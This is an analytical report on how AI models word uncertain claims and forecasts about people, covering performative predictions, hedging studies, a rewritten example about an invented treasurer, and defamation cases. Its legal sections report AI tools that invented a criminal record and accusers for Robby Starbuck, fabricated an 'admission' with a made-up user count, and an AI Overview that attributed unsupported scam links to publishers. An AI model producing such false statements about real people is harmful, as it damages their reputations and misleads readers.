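Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about a person can affect what it predicts, because people may read it and act on it. If a widely used model writes that Brennick will probably resign, her allies may abandon her, and she may resign for that reason, which makes the forecast look accurate. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of a forecast never finds out whether she would have paid the rent, so no one can show that the forecast was wrong. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If the harbour authority reads that its treasurer will probably miss a filing deadline, somebody will remind her, and the forecast will have helped her meet it.

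This feedback undermines the usual ways of grading confidence. Suppose that Brennick has a 20% chance of resigning if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a probability p changes her chance to

q = 0.2 + 0.5p.

Suppose a person has a 20% risk of some outcome, and publishing a forecast adds half the forecast figure to that risk. A forecast of 20% is then too low, because publishing it raises the risk to 30%. Only a forecast of 40% matches the resulting risk. A model that publishes 40% is perfectly calibrated, but its forecast has created half of that risk.

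The Brier score also stops rewarding honest forecasts. With this q, the expected score (p − q)² + q(1 − q) simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p. The model therefore gets the lowest and best score, 0.20, by stating 0%, even though Brennick would still have a 20% chance of resigning. The accurate forecast of 40% scores 0.24. A proper scoring rule is guaranteed to reward honest forecasts only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. This matters to developers who train models on scored forecasts and then publish their predictions.

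### The case against using such predictions, and a defence

Courts, lenders and public agencies already make decisions about people based on predictions of what they will do. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call this "predictive optimization" when the predictions come from machine learning. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that the same flaws recur across such systems and that better technology will not easily remove them. They would therefore presume every such system illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws.

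Some of their objections concern accuracy, such as the limits that the Fragile Families Challenge exposed and the drop in accuracy when a tool is used on a new population. Others would apply even to an accurate tool. The data may record a substitute for what matters, as when a system learns from arrests because nobody has a full record of crimes. People often have no practical way to contest a prediction. Knowing who is likely to fall behind on rent also doesn't show whether a payment plan, a grant or an eviction notice would help. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems*, where they argue that many automated systems are designed to predict, while the institutions that use them have to choose an action.

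The main reply is that somebody has to predict anyway. A judge deciding on bail must consider whether the defendant will return to court, and a judge's hunch has no published error rate and is at least as hard to contest as a model's prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used New York City arrest records to simulate release decisions based on an algorithm's estimates of risk. They estimated that such decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These results are simulated, and the algorithm was trained on court records only to estimate that risk.

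The strength of the objections also depends on what happens to the people a tool flags. If Saltmere's council uses the rent tool to decide which tenants to phone with an offer of help, it can reach 40 of the 50 in trouble with 135 calls instead of 1,000, and the people flagged by mistake get a phone call they didn't need. If landlords use the same flags to turn applicants away, 95 people who would have paid are refused a home. The objections to the second use are much stronger, though the predictions are identical.

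This defence applies to tools with known error rates and a defined use, and a general-purpose chatbot answering the landlord usually has neither. Unless its developer has measured how many future defaulters it correctly identifies and how many reliable tenants it flags by mistake, the chatbot cannot provide even the 30% figure, and it has no basis for telling the landlord that this applicant will miss her rent.

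## Wording a claim so that readers understand its status

The claim that Oda Brennick wrote the leaked budget memo is an inference, and a fairly strong one. A model has to word the claim so that a stranger can tell both.

### Five forms of marking

| Form | Example | Kind of claim | Degree of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging word | Brennick probably wrote the memo. | Not shown | Shown roughly |
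| Percentage | There is a 70% chance that Brennick wrote the memo. | Not shown | Shown exactly |
| Label | Inference: Brennick wrote the memo. | Shown | Not shown |
| Attribution | A former colleague says that Brennick wrote the memo. | Shown, as a report | Depends on how far the reader trusts the colleague |
| General disclaimer | This assistant can make mistakes. | Not shown | Not shown |

A hedging word is short and easy to read, while a percentage is more exact but may be falsely precise. Terranova and colleagues found that models asked for a percentage tended to give multiples of five. Stated confidence in an answer sometimes fell below 25%, even though the model had picked that answer from only four options and a random guess would be right 25% of the time. A developer should therefore print a percentage only if it comes from a method that has proved accurate on similar claims.

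Labels identify the kind of claim most directly, but a biography with a label on every sentence reads like a form. An ordinary verb can do the same job, as in "I infer" or "I predict". Giving the grounds often makes even that unnecessary:

> The memo is unsigned. Its phrasing matches memos that Brennick signed, and the file carries her login, so she probably wrote it.

Here "so" shows that the claim is an inference, "probably" shows the degree of confidence, and the rest gives the reader something to check. Stating the grounds for a claim also shows why a model is unsure, which no single number can do. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) contrasts "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". A question about Brennick's career could call for either response. If two people share her name, the user can say which one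 they mean, but if the model has no record of her career, the user has to look elsewhere.

### What "likely" means

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". An official asked Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the estimate, what the phrase meant. Kent said he meant odds of about 65/35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

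Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay that proposed a fixed probability range for each phrase. The US intelligence directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, now has a similar table with seven steps, compared with Kent's five between certainty and impossibility.

| Directive's terms | Directive's range | Kent's nearest term | Kent's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
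| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | None | |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | None | |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

The two scales define "likely" differently, and Kent treated it as a synonym for "probable". If a model is 85% confident that Brennick will stand again, her candidacy is "likely" on Kent's scale but "very likely" on the directive's. A scale helps only readers who have it in front of them, and a chatbot's users usually don't, so a model that uses one should put the range beside the word, as in "likely (55–80%)". Kent also wanted to keep "possible" for outcomes whose odds analysts could not estimate, which is close to what this report calls speculation.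 That is a good reason for a model not to write "possibly" when it could estimate the odds.

Researchers measure how people read phrases such as "it is likely" by asking them for numbers. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences of the form "[Speaker] believes it is likely that …" and asked how strongly the speaker believed the statement. They chose statements that nobody could verify, because people's own opinions of a statement might otherwise affect how they read the phrase. Readers of an answer about a local politician often have an opinion of her, so their readings of the phrase may vary even more than those in such an experiment.

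Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest chance that each hedging phrase suggested. The average range was about 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. For 11% of the phrases, some people's ranges did not overlap with the others'. In English, most of these splits came from one unusual reader, but "I guess" and "There's a chance this is correct" divided people more evenly. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures for the weakest hedges than English speakers did, and Japanese speakers gave lower figures for the strongest ones. These differences are rough because each language had only seven to ten usable participants, but they suggest that developers can't assume hedges will keep their strength when an English answer is translated word for word.

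### Whether hedges match the model's confidence

A hedge tells readers little unless the model uses it when it is in fact unsure. *Faithful hedging* is hedging that matches the model's own internal confidence, whether or not that confidence is accurate. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure it that later studies adopted. Each claim in an answer gets two numbers between 0 and 1. Its *decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would give it, judging by the wording alone. The model's *confidence* in it comes from repeated sampling, as the share of 20 fresh answers that do not contradict it. Then

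faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|.

Suppose a model writes, without hedging, that Brennick is the treasurer of Saltmere and that she used to work for Marlow Freight. Both claims have a decisiveness of 1. If none of 20 fresh answers contradicts the first claim and eight contradict the second, the model's confidence is 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second, and the answer scores 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.80. If the model had written that she "probably" used to work there, with a decisiveness of 0.7, the answer would have scored 0.95.

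The flat answer still scores 0.80 because half of its claims were easy. To stop easy claims from hiding the problem, the researchers average the score across confidence levels, weighting each level equally. A model that states everything flatly then scores about 0.5.

Five models from the GPT and Gemini families scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, they did not hedge at all. When the prompt asked them to hedge if unsure, the highest score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions that include many obscure subjects. Most other scores barely changed, because the models often hedged answers they were confident in and stated doubtful ones without hedging.

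*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Without a request to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Using the best of several simple requests for each model and question set raised this range to only 0.50 to 0.62. A longer instruction, which told the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging phrases, raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 on the questions with many obscure subjects. The largest gain in the study was 61%, and human judges preferred answers produced with the longer instruction to those from a simple request 83% of the time.

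Much of the improvement seems to come from the hedging phrases. When Liu and colleagues kept these but removed the description of self-awareness, GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.68 to 0.69, keeping about two-thirds of the gain. They also tested three calibration methods, which aim to make a model's confidence match its accuracy, and two of them cut GPT-4o-mini's score on the same questions from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. Developers therefore can't assume that better calibration also improves a model's wording.

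All these scores depend on how people read a hedge. A model might use hedges consistently in its own way, such as always saying "perhaps" when it is 90% confident, and a developer who knew this could translate them. Liu and Cohan looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over the sentences that contained it, then checked how well this average predicted its confidence in new sentences. The average was off by 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same set, and by 12 to 29 points on a different set. The confidence that "perhaps" expresses would therefore change if the user moved from science questions to questions about people.

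The averages for different hedges were also close together. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but much of that agreement came from sentences with no hedge. Without them, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So readers can learn something from whether these models hedge, but little from whether they choose "probably" or "I think". Instructions like those in *MetaFaith* brought the averages even closer together in the four models Liu and Cohan tried them on.

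Asking a model to hedge can also worsen the calibration of the confidence that the hedges should express. When Terranova and colleagues had models only answer multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the chosen options had an average calibration error of 0.11. When the prompt also asked for a hedge and gave examples, the error rose to 0.28. This suggests that a system should measure confidence in a separate run and then have a simple program pick one of two or three fixed phrases.

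Even perfectly faithful hedging leaves some errors. If a model has absorbed a newsletter about another Oda Brennick, it may name Marlow Freight in all 20 answers without hedging. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. They defend faithful hedging because declining to answer would withhold too much correct information. They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separates right from wrong answers about as well as published methods do. To bring its errors down to 5% by declining to answer, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If it hedges the doubtful answers instead, users keep that information and know to check it.

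That argument works well for a claim about Brennick's former employer but badly for a claim that she took a bribe, because a false accusation is harmful even when hedged. For accusations, withholding some true answers is often better than risking a false one.

### What readers do with hedges

People respond to hedges, though not always in proportion. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that opened with a given phrase.

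| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| It's most likely | 84% |
| I am sure it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

Each experiment had 25 participants, so one person moves a figure by four percentage points, and small differences mean nothing. Still, "most likely" did as well as "I am sure". If readers treat the two alike, "Brennick most likely took the money" is nearly as damaging as the flat accusation. Zhou and colleagues also found that an average of 47% of confident answers from the models, which are now old, were wrong, so readers who trusted confident wording would often have been misled.

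*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. The 301 participants read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, each with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. For a pair of answers, one right and one wrong, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was therefore a useful guide to their reliability, but the text they wrote conveyed very little of that information to readers.

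Length was part of the problem, because people trusted long explanations more than short ones even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In one part of the study, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A model that surrounds a weak claim about Brennick with three sentences of background could make the claim more convincing without adding evidence.

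Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write versions that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose with each step. The researchers then kept only the responses to versions whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these responses, readers' estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most readers lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. A hedge is more useful if readers can act on it, for example by checking the minutes.

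Whether a model hedges in the first person may also matter. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and most of them also saw answers from an invented AI search engine. Half of its answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers carried a hedge, whether or not the answer was right. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" made people agree with the system less and answer more accurately, mainly where the system was wrong. Since the hedges were unrelated to correctness, this gain probably came from people thinking or checking for themselves. Impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, though they may still be useful.

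Using the first person also helps a model avoid implying a public controversy about someone. "It is unclear whether Brennick took the money" suggests there is one, when perhaps nobody has ever accused her. "I found no evidence that she took the money" describes only the model's search. This wording is suitable if a user asks, but the model shouldn't raise the subject unprompted.

Marking uncertainty in more detail does not necessarily make readers more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Different groups saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, doubtful words shaded red, or no uncertainty information. Shading single words made people agree with the model more. Scores for each step made them search the web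 and open the linked pages less, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the uncertainty displays reliably improved accuracy.

The three displays also calculated uncertainty differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fineness. It is still a reason for caution about labeling every claim about a person. Readers may assume that unmarked words have been verified, and may rely on the label instead of the source. A label that links to the minutes at least gives them a reason to open the page.

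These experiments used trivia, exam questions and medical questions. Few participants probably cared which answer was true, but Brennick's opponents may want the accusation to be true and so ignore the hedge. Developers should therefore test their wording on claims about people before relying on these results.

### General disclaimers

Most chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that users often accept wrong answers anyway. They also cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. Both findings may be right, because a notice can lower trust in every answer without helping readers decide which ones to doubt.

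Suppose an answer about Brennick contains 19 true claims and one false one, and a reader is 90% confident in each. The reader's average Brier score, where lower is better, is (19 × 0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 20 = 0.05. If a disclaimer lowers the reader's confidence in every claim to 80%, the score worsens to (19 × 0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 20 = 0.07, because the reader is now less confident in the 19 true claims. A hedge that lowered confidence in the false claim alone to 50% would improve the score to 0.022.

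If the answer contained many more errors, the disclaimer would help. But even then it couldn't tell the reader which claims were wrong. Metzger and colleagues' result, as Villavicencio and colleagues describe it, concerns trust in the system, and doesn't show that a disclaimer makes anyone less likely to believe a specific accusation. (Whether a disclaimer protects the developer in court is a separate matter.)

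### One paragraph, rewritten

Leave the dredging contract aside, and suppose that a user asks a model about Brennick's record. The model writes:

> Oda Brennick may be the treasurer of Saltmere's harbour authority. In 2025, £1.5 million vanished from its reserve fund. She reportedly ignored warnings from the auditor. She is likely to run again in 2027. Some details may be inaccurate.

The model had better evidence than this suggests. The authority's website names Brennick as treasurer, and its minutes show that the board voted to spend the £1.5 million on storm repairs. Piet Harrow, a board member running for her post, told the *Saltmere Courier* that Brennick ignored two warnings from the auditor. The published audit reports mention no warnings. Nine of the last ten treasurers sought a second term, but Brennick told the *Courier* in May that she had not decided.

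| Original sentence | What is wrong | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Oda Brennick may be the treasurer of Saltmere's harbour authority. | It hedges a fact that the authority's own website states. | Oda Brennick is the treasurer of Saltmere's harbour authority. |
| In 2025, £1.5 million vanished from its reserve fund. | "Vanished" hints at theft, with no hedge and no source. | In 2025, the board voted to spend £1.5 million from its reserve fund on storm repairs, according to the minutes. |
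| She reportedly ignored warnings from the auditor. | It doesn't name the accuser, who wants her job. | Piet Harrow, who is running for her post, told the *Saltmere Courier* that she ignored two warnings from the auditor. The published audit reports mention none. |
| She is likely to run again in 2027. | It gives no grounds and leaves out what she said herself. | She told the *Courier* in May that she had not decided whether to run again. Nine of the last ten treasurers did, so I predict that she probably will. |
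| Some details may be inaccurate. | It applies equally to every sentence. | I found nothing about her plans dated after May. |

The original paragraph contains plenty of hedges, so a developer who only counted them would rate it well, but they are in the wrong places. It hedges the claim about Brennick's job, which is safe to state, and states without qualification that the money disappeared. This is worse than no hedging, because a reader who sees "may be" in the first sentence could reasonably conclude that the model would have hedged the second if there were any doubt.

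"Reportedly" implies a source without naming one. The source could be a court judgment, an anonymous post or Brennick's rival, or the model may have added the word without any report. As with "is expected to", the model should name the source or drop the claim.

Hedging every claim in the paragraph would make them all sound equally doubtful. It would then say that Brennick is apparently the treasurer, the board may have paid for repairs, and she possibly ignored warnings, although the model has official records for two of these claims and a rival's word for the third. Yona, Geva and Matias point out that such hedges can match a model's overall error rate without showing readers how reliable any single answer is. In response to the complaint that users dislike constant hedging, they propose hedging only specific details, such as one date. The rewritten paragraph likewise has only one "probably".

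A later summary can still distort the good version. Suppose the user pastes it into another model, asks for one line, and gets "Brennick, who ignored two warnings from the auditor, will run again." This presents a rival's accusation as fact and a forecast as certain. Repeated summaries increase the risk. If each summary kept a given hedge 90% of the time, the hedge would survive three summaries in a row only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

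No wording can guarantee that a summary will preserve a claim's status, but some wordings make it harder to lose. In "Brennick ignored two warnings, according to Harrow", a summariser can cut the last three words and leave a complete sentence that states the accusation as fact. In "Harrow accuses Brennick of ignoring two warnings", the accuser is the subject and "accuses" is the verb, so removing either means rewriting the sentence. "Brennick has not said whether she will run again" is safer than "Brennick will probably run again", which becomes an unqualified prediction if "probably" is cut. Developers can easily test a wording by having several models summarise an answer and checking whether the summaries still name the accuser.

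## Defamation law and predictions about people

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. Judges distinguish statements of fact from other speech mainly by asking whether evidence could prove a claim true or false. They usually group predictions with opinions, and their categories are coarser than a careful answer needs.

### What a claimant has to prove

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams lists five elements of defamation under Delaware law. The statement must be defamatory, which roughly means that it would lower other people's opinion of someone. The defendant must have published it to a third party, it must refer to the claimant, the third party must understand that it is defamatory, and the claimant must suffer an injury.

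Suppose a chatbot tells a voter in Saltmere that Oda Brennick took a bribe. The accusation is defamatory, and her name and town identify her. Telling one voter counts as publication, though telling only Brennick would not. For some serious accusations, a claimant in Delaware does not have to prove a specific financial loss.

The US Constitution adds requirements, which the Supreme Court reviewed in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). A public official or public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private people need only prove a lesser fault, such as carelessness, because they have fewer chances to respond and have not sought public attention. Brennick holds elected office, so she would have to prove actual malice for claims about her work, but a woman applying to rent a flat would not.

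Actual malice is a state of mind, and probably nobody at the company that built the chatbot had thought about Brennick. Grimmelmann, in *The Defamation Machine*, asks whether rules about knowledge and recklessness make sense when the "defendant" is a computer system. If a company is the defendant, US courts require the claimant to show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper, that might be the editor who approved the article. But no employee reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so a claimant has to rely on what employees knew earlier, for example from a letter of complaint.

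### When an opinion implies a fact

In 1974, a fight at a high school wrestling match in Ohio injured several people. The home team's coach, Michael Milkovich, testified about it at an official hearing and later in court. A newspaper columnist then wrote that the school had "beat the law with the 'big lie'" and implied that Milkovich had lied under oath. The Ohio courts eventually treated the column as protected opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and refused to create a separate constitutional exemption for anything a speaker calls an opinion.

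Under *Milkovich*, a statement on a matter of public concern is protected if it can't be proved false, or if no reasonable reader would take it as stating actual facts about a person. "In my opinion Mayor Jones is a liar" is not protected, because it implies that the speaker knows of a lie. An opinion that the mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin is protected, because no evidence could refute it. Obvious exaggeration is also protected. In an earlier case, a newspaper had reported that residents called a developer's negotiating position "blackmail", and the Court thought even a careless reader would see that nobody was accusing the developer of a crime. The column about Milkovich, by contrast, read as a serious charge of perjury, and anyone could check it by comparing what he said on the two occasions.

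A hedge makes little difference to this test. The Court quoted an appeals judge, Henry Friendly, who had warned that libel law would be useless if writers could escape it with the words "I think". "Brennick probably took the money" therefore gets almost no protection from "probably". (The Court left open whether the requirement of provable falsity also applies to defendants outside the media, and it is unclear on which side of that line a chatbot's developer falls.)

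Stating the grounds for a guess can help more. Justice William Brennan dissented from Chief Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion but accepted nearly all of its reasoning. In Brennan's example, a speaker explains that he has never met Jones and that Jones claims to be 25 but looks 16, then adds, "I think Jones lied about his age just now." The listener can tell that the speaker is guessing from only those facts. Brennan would protect that guess if it was sincere. But the majority warned that an opinion with its facts attached may still imply a falsehood if those facts are wrong or incomplete, or if the speaker misjudges them.

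A model might infer that Brennick wrote a leaked memo, and give as its reasons that the phrasing matches hers and the file carries her login. On Brennan's approach, readers can recognise this as conjecture and judge it for themselves. The statement is still legally risky under the majority's approach if it leaves out that three colleagues used the same login. Either way, giving the reasons is safer than writing only "I think Brennick leaked it", which suggests private knowledge. The media lawyers Counts and Argentieri, in *Demystifying the Law on Opinion*, similarly describe the central question as whether a reasonable reader would take the statement to imply a defamatory fact, or that the speaker knows of one.

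### Why a bare prediction usually escapes

In *Milici v NYP Holdings, Inc*, a New York trial judge treated a newspaper's forecast as opinion (Billings, 2020). Two men had sued the *New York Post* over its coverage of a federal prosecution against them. One article said that prosecutors would call a woman who "is expected to tell the jury" about sexual acts with the men. The judge dismissed the claim, holding that an expectation about what may occur is a prediction that conveys no actual facts, and that courts treat it as an opinion even if the event never happens.

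The men replied that the article implied it had an unnamed source. Billings accepted that an opinion can be grounds for a lawsuit if it suggests that the writer knows damaging facts the reader doesn't, but held that having an unnamed source is not itself a damaging fact about the men. The article also linked to an earlier story, so readers could see any facts the link implied.

This decision comes from one trial judge, whose reasoning is generous to the newspaper. Like "is expected to resign", the phrase "is expected to tell the jury" suggests something about the present, namely that the woman has already told somebody this story. If she had told nobody, that suggestion would have been false when the article appeared.

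Matsumi and Solove (2025) argue in *The Prediction Society* that nobody can verify a prediction until the event happens, so the person it concerns cannot challenge it as false. That usually defeats a defamation claim in the US, where claimants in most disputes of this kind must prove falsity. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much either. New York gives people one year to sue for libel, and the men in *Milici* had already conceded that they were too late to sue over several earlier articles. If a model predicts that Brennick will be in prison within two years, her time to sue could run out before the prediction fails.

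In the subtitle of *Prediction as Defamation*, a paper on the programme of the 2022 We Robot conference, Hideyuki Matsumi asks whether predictive AI is "Asserting a Fact or Expressing an Opinion". Often it does both in one sentence. For example, "The tool gives Brennick a 70% risk of misusing funds" contains a forecast, which nobody can refute yet, and a claim that the tool calculated the figure from her data. The second claim is already false if the tool used somebody else's criminal record.

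The sentences below about the invented treasurer show how small changes in wording can add a claim of fact to a forecast. The last column is a judgment about how a US court would probably apply *Milkovich*.

| Sentence | Claim about the past or present | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Brennick will lose her post. | None | Protected |
| Brennick will lose her post because she took bribes. | She took bribes. | Open to a lawsuit |
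| Brennick will destroy the files again. | She has destroyed files before. | Open to a lawsuit |
| Brennick will go to prison once people see what I have seen. | The speaker has seen evidence of a crime. | Open to a lawsuit |
| Prosecutors have charged Brennick, so I predict that she will lose her post. | Prosecutors have charged her. | Protected if they have |

An opinion can also imply something about the work behind it. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), investors sued a pharmacy company that had said it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out wrong. But it can mislead investors if the speaker omits facts about how it was formed, and those facts conflict with what investors would reasonably assume. The Court gave the example of a company that says "We believe our conduct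 is lawful" without having asked a lawyer.

*Omnicare* is about securities law, so it does not decide defamation cases. Its reasoning still fits a statement by a model such as "Having reviewed the evidence, I expect a court to convict Brennick." If the model ran no search and read no documents, its claim to have reviewed the evidence is false, even if a court later convicts her.

### An invented record in *Starbuck v. Google*

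The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over 22 outputs of its AI tools. One output, from 19 August 2025, described Starbuck as an unacceptable risk to children because of a "confirmed criminal record". The lawsuit describes the record as fictitious, and Google has not argued that any of the outputs is true.

That output combines an assessment of future danger with a claim about the past. On its own, the assessment would be as hard to prove false as "Brennick is dangerous", but court files can show whether the criminal record exists. By the reasoning in *Milkovich*, the invented record makes the whole sentence grounds for a lawsuit, and changing "poses a risk" to "may pose a risk" would not help. The word "confirmed" makes it worse, because readers will take it to mean that somebody has checked.

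Nine of the other outputs said that people had accused Starbuck of things such as assault or stalking. If the accusers don't exist, as Starbuck alleges, "several women have accused him" is as false as "he did it", and its careful wording makes it more believable.

On 24 July 2026, Adams only refused Google's request to dismiss the case. At that stage, a Delaware judge accepts the claimant's allegations as true and asks only whether the claim could succeed, which is a lower bar than in federal courts. Google assumed for this request that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether it can. Adams also did not analyse the output about children separately. No court has yet found that any of the 22 outputs was defamatory or that Google was at fault.

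Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 outputs dates from 14 August. Adams thought it possible that the letters identified the same false claims, that they reached the people responsible, and that those people did nothing. If Starbuck can prove this, it would be evidence of actual malice. A developer who ignores a specific complaint will therefore find it much harder to defend a repeat of the same error as an accident.

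Some of the other allegations rest on the AI's own output. Starbuck says that a Google tool generated statements admitting that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it was deliberately biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams let both allegations stand for now because nobody had yet produced evidence about what information the tool could access. They deserve little weight until Google's own records support them. A language model keeps no count of the people it has misinformed, so unless the tool had access to such a count, the figure was probably made up too.

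### The Munich judgment

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich, Germany, granted two publishing companies a preliminary injunction ordering Google to stop repeating statements its AI had generated about them, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Someone had searched for the name of the publishers' business together with the German word for a scam. Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with the search results, began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It also linked the publishers to companies that trap people in subscriptions.

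According to the trade publication PPC Land, which analysed the written judgment, none of the cited web pages made that connection. The first cited page, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and contained claims found in no source. The judges reasoned that if Google were not liable for those claims, the publishers would have nobody to sue, since the owners of the cited pages had never made them.

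The judges then decided whether each statement was a fact or an opinion.

| Statement about the publishers | How the court treated it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| They are known for dubious practices, and people often see them as a scam. | An opinion, because fact and evaluation are inseparable | Prohibited, because it rested mainly on a false connection |
| They have links to subscription-trap companies. | A factual claim | Prohibited, because Google could not show it was true |
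| They bill people after phone calls that never took place. | A factual claim | Prohibited for the same reason |
| They work with a debt collection agency. | A claim too mild to make Google prove it | Not prohibited, because the publishers did not prove it false |
| They sell subscriptions unethically. | At most a conclusion readers might draw, since the overviews did not state it | Not prohibited |

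German law protects opinions even when they are badly argued, but courts weigh that protection against the harm to reputation, and they give little weight to an opinion that rests on invented facts. The result is much the same as under *Milkovich*, but an American court would ask what facts the opinion implied, while the Munich court accepted that the statement was an opinion and then looked at what it was based on. A forecast such as "these publishers will go on cheating customers" would presumably also get little protection if its only support was the false connection.

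The two systems differ more sharply on proof. The Munich court required Google to prove that the damaging factual claims were true. Google pointed to customer reviews, but these complained about poor service and did not show that the publishers had billed people for phone calls that never took place. In a similar American dispute, the claimant would often have to prove the claim false, by showing either that the calls did take place or that no such bills existed.

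The last row of the table also matters for wording, because a court in Munich will prohibit an implied conclusion only if the text forces it on readers. A model that writes "Brennick signed the contract, and her cousin owns part of the firm" states two recorded facts and lets readers suspect favoritism. German law may allow this, but a fair answer would include any evidence the model has against that suspicion, such as a competitive tender.

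The claimants were companies relying on corporate personality rights, so the judgment does not directly settle what a person like Brennick could claim. It is also preliminary and open to appeal. Appeals over preliminary injunctions cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for such disputes. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court may still rule on the wider issue, because it can hear an appeal in a separate unfair competition case from Hamm. Vetrugno also describes a Hamburg decision from September 2025 that applied personality rights to a statement a chatbot had made up. In the same month, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful but dismissed the case because the summary was not false.

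### Opinions that nobody holds

The Munich judges had another reason to give the opinion about the publishers less weight: an algorithm had produced it, so it did not express anyone's conviction. This raises a problem for all predictions by models, because older defences for opinion assume that the speaker believes it. The common-law defence of "fair comment", which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Milkovich*, generally covered only the speaker's actual opinion. In a footnote, the Court also observed that "I think Jones lied" can be false either because Jones did not lie or because the speaker does not think he did.

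England and Wales have a similar condition in statute. Under section 3 of the Defamation Act 2013, a defendant can rely on *honest opinion* if the statement was an opinion, if it indicated in general or specific terms what the opinion was based on, and if an honest person could have held the opinion on the basis of any fact that existed at the time. The defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion.

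Suppose a chatbot tells an English reader, "Brennick probably knew that her cousin owned part of the firm, since she attended the meeting at which the clerk named the owners." English courts can treat an inference like this as opinion. The sentence states its basis, the minutes confirm her attendance, and an honest person could draw the same conclusion. But the company that runs the chatbot has never considered the question, so it doesn't hold the opinion. If judges read the statute literally, Brennick could defeat the defence of honest opinion by pointing this out.

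Under a separate rule in the Act, people who publish somebody else's opinion lose the defence if they knew, or ought to have known, that the author did not hold it. Applying that rule would mean treating the model as an author with opinions of its own, which many philosophers would resist. A court might instead decide that the condition is meant to catch insincere people and serves no purpose here. Until a court decides that, a developer in England cannot safely assume that a model's well-explained inference is protected as a columnist's would be.

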